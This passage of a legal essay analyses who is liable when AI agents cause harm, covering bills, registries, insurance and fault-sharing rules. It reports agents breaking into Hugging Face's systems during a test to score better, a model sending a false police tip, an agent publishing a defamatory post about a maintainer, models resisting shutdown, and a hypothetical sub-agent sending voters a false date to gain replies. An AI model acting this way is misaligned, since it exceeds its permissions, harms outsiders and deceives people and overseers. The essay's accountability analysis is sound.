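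Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, took a similar view at a House hearing on 2 December. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, quotes him as saying that such incidents "trace back to human decisions". People built the test environments, chose the goals and supervised the runs, and the law can require them to take reasonable care in doing so. Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, wanted to know where existing laws fall short before writing new ones. He also said that a rule that takes two or three years to develop may arrive after the technology has changed completely.

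Two law professors doubt that existing law covers every harmful act by an AI agent. Gabriel Weil warned that an agent might do something for which a human would be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law", according to Stanciuc. Paul Ohm told senators that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in them.

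Ohm is more optimistic about civil law. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he said the common law is flexible enough for new situations, and that state tort law and the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could apply. He thought criminal law might fail in some cases because it requires proof of intent.

Separating civil from criminal liability resolves much of this disagreement. The human decisions Chilson points to are a sound basis for a negligence claim, but neither they nor Ferguson's comparison with a tool proves an intentional crime. If a man's chainsaw slips and cuts his neighbour, he may have to pay for the injury, but he hasn't committed an intentional assault. The comparison is also weakest for the attack itself, because OpenAI told its agents to take a test and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face.

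California is suing OpenAI over the attack under existing civil law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state's claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither claim requires proof that OpenAI wanted to break into anything. The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

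A private victim may have a weaker case than the state. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, but courts in many states are reluctant to make one business compensate another for purely financial losses when the two have no contract. Weil's warning seems too broad for the attack on Hugging Face, because the state has a serious civil case, but it could be right about a developer that took every reasonable precaution.

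### Judging the conduct and ignoring the intention

Copyright, free speech and criminal law often make liability depend on what someone intended, so people could avoid liability by using software that has no intentions. Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards, such as reasonable care, to prevent this.

In the Hugging Face case, a court applying such a standard would examine how OpenAI isolated its tests, who was monitoring them, and why it restarted them in July. It wouldn't need to establish what anyone intended. The standard would also suit the British test, because a court could judge each organisation's choices separately. It might find that the institute was careless to leave the internet connected and that Anthropic reasonably relied on a government body to contain the model, or the reverse.

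Objective standards work well when the result is a payment or a court order, but prison is much harder to justify on that basis. Legislatures do punish some carelessness as a crime, usually when somebody has died. Extending that to every badly supervised AI agent could send an engineer to prison for a mistake that would get most professionals sued.

### Treating the act as a human's

A court could instead ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls this the "Fictive Approach". It is easy to adopt because it requires no new kind of legal person, and it matches how people already talk about software that breaks the rules. Ohm's exercise of swapping "AI agent" for "OpenAI employee" is an informal version of this approach.

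The approach would change the Hugging Face case. According to the LASST complaint, METR found that some agents described their conduct in their written reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". A human hacker who had written that would struggle to deny knowing that he lacked permission. Similarly, when the British institute replayed its scenario, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

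These records are weaker evidence than a human's diary, since a model's stated reasoning may not explain what it does. LawAI adds that some conduct has no human equivalent. AI agents may soon copy themselves, erase their own memories or talk to hundreds of people at once, and a jury would have to imagine a person doing so. Even if a court agreed that the attack would have been a crime had a person carried it out, it might still need another rule to convict OpenAI.

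Anthropic's fake police tip is a simpler case. In many places, a person who knowingly gives the police false information can be committing a crime, so the false content would make the tip unlawful. The hacking statutes don't obviously apply to it.

### Giving AI agents duties of their own

LawAI prefers the "Actual Approach", under which AI agents would have legal duties but no rights. It says that no law currently applies to AI agents, so telling one to follow the law is like telling a cow to follow it. A legislature could make the law apply to AI agents without making them persons in any wider sense, and could then write duties specifically for them.

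Giving AI agents legal duties would remove the main obstacle to applying employers' vicarious liability to their acts, which is that software owes no duties to breach. If OpenAI's agents had owed Hugging Face a duty to stay out of its computers, they would have breached it, and Hugging Face could have argued that OpenAI was vicariously liable.

OpenAI would have a weak argument if it replied that the agents had acted outside the job it gave them, as Morrison's auditor did when he leaked payroll data out of spite. The agents apparently broke in to do better on the test that OpenAI had set them, which looks more like doing an authorised job in an unauthorised way.

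The British test would be harder to apply. The institute was directing the model's work, but Anthropic had shaped its behaviour, and either could claim the other was the employer. Courts face the same question when one firm lends a worker to another, and they mainly ask who had the right to control the work at the time. On that basis the institute would be the more likely employer, even if the fault lay in Anthropic's training.

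A legal duty also doesn't establish intent. LawAI accepts that legislatures or courts may need new rules to decide when an AI agent meets a statute's mental-state requirements. Most of the original problem would therefore remain for crimes such as hacking.

### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to address hacking directly by amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Early reports differ on the status of their AI Agent Accountability Act. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that they had formally introduced it, while *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) says they had only announced it.

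In *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) summarises the bill's separate tests for operators and developers. An operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its AI agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. Roll Call describes the two targets as reckless deployment and reckless design.

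The developer's test is much easier for a prosecutor to meet. "Should have known" is close to the standard for military commanders, and failing to take reasonable precautions is ordinarily negligence. Murphy has said executives could go to prison, a severe penalty for that kind of fault.

OpenAI was both the developer and the operator in the Hugging Face case. As developer, it knew that its agents might be able to hack, since it was testing that ability, so the dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. As operator, it would be liable only if prosecutors could show what its staff knew when they restarted the tests. Even if the bill passed, nobody could be convicted under it for July's attack, because the US Constitution bans retroactive criminal laws.

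In the British test, the institute would be the operator and Anthropic the developer. A foreign government body would probably claim immunity in a US court, leaving Anthropic as the only practical defendant. Anthropic could answer that the safeguards were off because the institute needed to see what the model could do without them. A court should take that defense seriously, because developers who risk prison whenever they remove safeguards for a test may stop letting outsiders test their most dangerous models. The bill would be safer if a properly isolated test environment could count as a reasonable safeguard.

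The bill wouldn't help with Anthropic's fake police tip because the tip wasn't hacking. Bailey's doubt about amending the Act also applies here, since he told Johnson that hacking laws are supposed to be technology-neutral.

According to LaCasse, Ohm has also suggested that Congress let victims sue developers and deployers for losses whenever an AI agent carries out a cyberattack, and make developers and deployers strictly liable for serious physical injury or death. The first change would give Hugging Face a clear claim under federal law, but the second would not help it because nobody was hurt.

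### The polling-date case

If the volunteer's texting assistant gave 40,000 voters the wrong polling date by mistake, treating the software as a human would not change whether anyone was guilty of deceiving voters. A human canvasser who honestly misread the date wouldn't be guilty either.

A sub-agent's records might show that it had the correct date but sent a false one because that kept more people replying to its texts. A human canvasser who did that could be prosecuted, but the sub-agent could not, and neither could the volunteer, the party or the start-up if none of them knew. The Hawley-Murphy bill wouldn't apply, because sending a false text isn't hacking. An objective standard would at least let a court ask why the start-up rewarded its software for replies and never checked what the texts said.

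## When those responsible cannot be found, cannot pay or must share the loss

A valid claim is worth little if the victim can't find the defendant or the defendant has no money. Both problems are likely with AI agents, because almost anyone can run one anonymously, and an agent can do far more damage than its operator can pay for. When several parties are liable, someone also has to bear the share of any party that has vanished or gone bankrupt.

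### The operator who stayed anonymous

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, free charting software that people download about 130 million times a month. The project began to require a human who understood each change because AI agents had been sending it so much poor code, as he explains in a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). In February 2026 he rejected a small speed improvement from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

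The agent's operator came forward anonymously in the middle of the month, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh reproduces the operator's statement in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator described the agent as a social experiment, had told it to fix bugs and blog often, and usually answered its questions with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator claimed not to have read the attack before it went online. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally and left it running. The agent ran for six days after the attack.

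The agent had a file of standing instructions that described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared. Shambaugh estimated how likely each of three explanations was. The explanations would have different legal consequences if the post was defamatory.

| What may have happened | Shambaugh's odds | The operator's position |
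|---|---|---|
| The agent attacked him without instruction or approval | 75% | Liable if careless in setting up or supervising the agent |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | Directly liable for a deliberate attack |
| A human wrote it and pretended to be an AI agent | 5% | The writer is directly liable |

Even on the first explanation, the operator looks careless. An agent with combative instructions could publish anything about real people, and nobody checked its posts. The attack also stayed online after the operator knew about the reaction, which is some evidence of ratification.

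None of this helps a victim who doesn't know whom to sue. In Shambaugh's case, the agent's operator had switched between several companies' models, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but kept them private because he didn't want a witch hunt. In the United States, a victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask a judge to order a website to disclose the account holder's details, but that costs money and the details may be false.

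### Two meanings of identifying an AI agent

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and brings in cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

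"Thin" identification would link each of these agents to a human, as banks must link accounts to customers. A court could then ask whether that person had done anything wrong. "Thick" identification would sort the agents into lasting units with consistent goals, so that the law could penalise the right unit.

The paper argues that the law should reach both AI agents and the humans they act for, because humans can't watch every step their agents take. It compares a law that reaches only the humans to one that could punish Walmart, but not its employee, when the employee commits murder. Walmart may have been unable to foresee the crime, but the employee could have chosen not to commit it.

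A penalty also has to fall on whoever made the choice. In another of the paper's examples, Anna gets the blame whenever her identical twin Betty behaves badly. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, she has no reason to stop. With AI agents, it is hard even to count the "twins". Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which some models resisted shutdown, and resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy. Shutting down one copy may therefore do little to deter an agent that has others.

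### Companies run by AI agents

The paper's solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. A public registry would record its owners, and its agents would have to present a digital credential whenever they acted for it. The agent in charge could give others limited credentials, such as one for spending up to $100. If an agent used a valid credential to do something harmful, the A-corp couldn't escape liability by arguing that the agent had exceeded its instructions.

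This deals with thin identification simply, since the credential leads to the company and the registry leads to its owners. The argument about thick identification is more speculative. AI agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and a court could take both from an A-corp that did harm. That would give the agents running it a reason to avoid harm and to keep control away from agents with different goals. A-corps that gave control to the wrong agents would run out of money and disappear.

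In an online simulation by Arbel and colleagues, language models change their behaviour as the legal consequences change. This is evidence about deliberate choices, but many accidents in this field are mistakes. An agent that misreads a date isn't weighing up a fine, although a fine might lead the agents running its company to check dates more carefully.

The authors don't expect enough people to adopt A-corps by choice. A business can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but a pedestrian can't choose which AI-driven vehicle hits her. The authors would eventually require AI agents to act through A-corps when they do anything significant in public, and require businesses and websites to check the credentials. If such a law had covered GitHub, the site where MJ Rathbun offered its code, Shambaugh might have been able to trace the operator through the registry.

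### Would the owners hide behind the company?

Shareholders normally lose only what they have invested in a company. An owner could put $5,000 into an A-corp and keep the profits while its agents took large risks. If the agents caused a $400,000 loss, the victim might collect only $5,000.

Arbel and colleagues would still keep limited liability, at least at first. They point out that an owner could lose her whole investment, and that courts can make owners pay personally ("pierce the veil") when a company has too little capital or serves to conceal fraud. Even under limited liability, owners who order a wrong or carelessly create a dangerous AI system are liable for their own conduct. If an owner couldn't practically have prevented the harm, they think making her pay would deter nothing. They also expect limited liability to attract people to a system that makes them traceable, and would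 accept tougher rules if experience showed they were needed.

The reply is only partly convincing. Liability can deter an owner who cannot make an agent safer, because she can decide not to run it. Liability also compensates victims, who need the money whether or not anyone could have prevented the accident. And piercing the corporate veil is difficult. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case that the paper cites, a taxi owner had split his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The court held that this alone wasn't enough to make him personally liable to an injured pedestrian.

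An owner of AI agents could copy the taxi owner and register a company for each agent. One answer is that registration fees, capital requirements and inconvenience would discourage this. But software can fill in the forms, so the capital requirement would have to be large to be a deterrent.

### Senator Warner's registry

US Senator Mark Warner has proposed a more modest registry. His AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July 2026 as S. 5051, would let people use AI agents to shop, post and manage accounts for them on large online platforms. Companies offering these agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could remove those that broke the rules.

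The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), a discussion draft published in June, would give the agents duties much like those of a human fiduciary. An agent couldn't benefit itself at the user's expense, ignore the user's reasonable expectations or cause her foreseeable harm. It would have to act with the care of a prudent person and keep records for her. It could pass her authority to another company's AI agent only with her specific permission, and the second agent would owe her the same duties. No contract or terms of service could remove these duties.

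These rules would stop a shopping assistant from favouring a seller that had a deal with the assistant's maker, and a vaguely named default setting wouldn't count as permission to delegate.

The bill does much less for strangers. Warner said AI agents "must be accountable to the people they serve", according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026), and the duties in his draft protect users. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority, or when an agent can legally bind its user. The bill also doesn't address agents that operate a user's browser as if they were the user. The registry probably wouldn't have identified MJ Rathbun's operator, because it covers agents that use special interfaces to act for a platform's users, and MJ Rathbun had its own accounts.

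### Reaching a richer party

Economists call people who can't pay for the harm they cause "judgment-proof". Consider a small firm with $50,000 whose AI agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1,000,000 loss. A safety check costing $3,000 would remove the risk. The check is worth buying, since it prevents an expected loss of $10,000 a year. But the firm can't lose more than $50,000, so its own expected loss is only $500, and it saves money by skipping the check.

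A richer company may have some control over the firm, perhaps because the firm sells under its brand. If that company were liable, it would face almost the whole $10,000, so it would pay for the check or insist on it. Arbel and colleagues cite Alan Sykes's 1984 article *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* for the general argument that making principals liable can lead to better precautions and a better division of risk.

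The argument depends on how much control the host has. A host that supplies computing power to thousands of firms may be unable to tell which of them skip the check. If it were liable for all of them, it would have to charge every customer more or turn small ones away, and some careful firms would give up work worth far more than the risk, which economists call over-deterrence.

Kolt suggests allocating liability by each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. These criteria often point to different parties, as when a small firm can run the check that would prevent the harm but a large host has the money to remedy it. Ability to prevent harm should come first, since wealth alone doesn't justify liability.

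Under a control test, a company may deliberately give up control to avoid liability. Courts can limit this by asking what control the company could reasonably have kept.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can pay the victim without making a distant company liable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that insurance has to be compulsory for firms with few assets, because they have little reason to buy cover for losses they would never pay. The paper cites strong evidence from environmental law that such judgment-proof firms behave as the theory predicts, and some evidence that compulsory insurance helps.

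The small firm would have to pay a premium of at least $10,000 a year without the check and very little with it, so the $3,000 check would now save it money. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm runs the check. If it can't, it must charge careful and careless firms the same premium, and the firm goes back to skipping the check. Requiring the firm to hold more money of its own may then work better, though that would keep many small businesses out.

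*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes that the law require a minimum level of insurance, with higher premiums for agents that act more independently in sensitive work and lack safety mechanisms. Insurers may not be ready to set such prices. In surveys cited by *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), nearly half of the underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their policyholders managed AI risks adequately, but only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The gap is worrying, though the surveys asked different questions and so don't prove the underwriters wrong.

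Losses may also come all at once. Most of a car insurer's customers won't crash on the same day, but a flaw in one popular model could affect thousands of policyholders within hours. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that explicit cover for a large company's AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030, if insurers work together to make the risk insurable. It expects premiums to be higher and harder to set if no one tries to control the most extreme losses.

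Ordinary liability insurance doesn't help when nobody can find the operator. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses compensation schemes that pay without deciding who was at fault. British motor insurers jointly fund one for people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. In the United States, a tax on each vaccine dose pays for a compensation fund. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) reports that about 60% of the fund's awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury.

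A similar fund, paid for by a small charge on the use of AI models, could compensate someone who lost their savings to an untraceable agent. But a flat charge would give careless operators no reason to improve, so the fund should be able to recover its money from any operator it later found. It would also be much harder to decide how much to pay for a damaged reputation, as in Shambaugh's case, than for a hospital bill.

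### Dividing a $1,000,000 loss

A flower grower loses $1 million of stock because a chain of AI agents sends refrigerated lorries to the wrong city. A court finds three companies careless. A scheduling start-up, whose agent changed the address, is 50% at fault. A logistics firm, which ran the coordinating agent and never checked the change, is 30% at fault. A map company, which supplied old data, is 20% at fault. The start-up is bankrupt and pays nothing.

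Under joint and several liability, the grower can collect the whole $1,000,000 from either of the other two companies, which then divide the loss. If the law spreads the start-up's half in proportion to their fault, the logistics firm bears $600,000 in total and the map company $400,000. If the law doesn't spread it, whichever company the grower sued bears that half alone.

Under proportional liability, each company owes only its own share. The grower gets $300,000 from the logistics firm and $200,000 from the map company, and loses the other $500,000.

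A legislature could also presume that the coordinating agent's operator was responsible for the entire loss unless the operator proved the others' shares. The logistics firm would pay $1,000,000 if it could prove nothing. If it proved only the map company's share, it would pay $800,000 and the map company would pay $200,000. If it proved both shares, the result would be the same as under proportional liability.

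| Rule | Logistics firm | Map company | Grower's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability, missing half spread by fault | $600,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Proportional liability | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Presumption, logistics firm proves nothing | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Presumption, logistics firm proves all the shares | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |

The presumption mainly solves a problem of evidence. The grower doesn't have to reconstruct what passed between the agents, and the logistics firm has a strong reason to keep records of each handoff. But the presumption doesn't solve the problem of bankruptcy. If the logistics firm's records are good, the grower is half a million dollars short again, and if the coordinator is the bankrupt company, the presumption is useless to her.

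Hilbert suggests a related model from US toxic waste cleanup law, under which each contributor is liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. All three companies would then bear the burden of proof, which seems fairer when the coordinator only passed on bad data.

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that courts already use joint and several liability when they can't separate the causes of a harm. It is also the rule under the EU's Product Liability Directive. Many US states have moved towards proportional liability because joint and several liability can be harsh. Under joint and several liability, if the logistics firm also went bankrupt, the map company would owe the grower $1,000,000 for a mistake that was 20% of the problem.

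*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) proposes that states with proportional liability make an exception for careless deployers and users of generative AI. Nevada and Oregon already make exceptions for some kinds of environmental harm. The paper's experiments with mock jurors raise the concern that blame can shift from an AI system to its user. If jurors moved 20 percentage points of the blame from the logistics firm to the bankrupt start-up, the grower would lose another $200,000 under proportional liability. The findings also suggest that jurors wouldn't blame innocent deployers just to get the victim paid, although real jurors facing a ruined grower might be more tempted.

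Joint and several liability seems the better rule here. Somebody must bear the start-up's half under any rule, and of the three remaining parties, only the grower did nothing wrong. The companies also chose to connect their agents to the start-up's, so they could have asked whether the start-up was insured. A company whose fault was tiny should be an exception, and some states protect such defendants by applying the rule only above a certain share of the fault.

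### Promises between the companies

Companies often agree in advance who will bear a loss. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover what another has to pay. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that suppliers of generative AI already make such promises to business customers.

Suppose the map company had promised to cover everything the logistics firm had to pay over the flowers. Under joint and several liability, the map company would bear the whole $1,000,000. Under proportional liability, it would bear $500,000 (its own $200,000 plus the logistics firm's $300,000), and the grower would still be $500,000 short.

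The grower never agreed to the clause, so it doesn't bind her. She can still sue the logistics firm, which can't make her claim from the map company instead. If the map company broke its promise or went bankrupt, the logistics firm would bear the loss. For the same reason, an indemnity from the start-up would now be worth almost nothing. A clause in the grower's own contract, however, may limit what she can claim from the company she signed with.

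A large company can use indemnities to shift losses onto small suppliers that could never pay them. Such an indemnity offers little protection when a loss occurs, so a careful buyer would also ask for proof of insurance.

### The polling-date case

A voter could normally use the start-up's customer records to trace the volunteer who used its texting assistant. If the volunteer had run free software at home with a prepaid phone number, those records wouldn't exist, and the volunteer would be as anonymous as MJ Rathbun's operator. A registry would help only if phone companies had to check an AI agent's credentials before delivering its messages.

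Even if the volunteer is found, they may be unable to pay. If a statute set damages at just $100 for each false text, 40,000 texts would cost $4 million, more than most volunteers or young start-ups could pay.

The voters would then want to collect from the party, but joint and several liability applies only to those who are already liable. The voters would first have to show that the party was careless with its voter list or was legally responsible for the volunteer or the start-up. If they proved the party was even 10% at fault, it could owe the full $4 million under joint and several liability, or $400,000 under proportional liability.

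A party worried about this could require the start-up to show that it has insurance for false messages before using the party's voter list. The insurer would probably ask how the start-up checks the polling date before agreeing to cover it.
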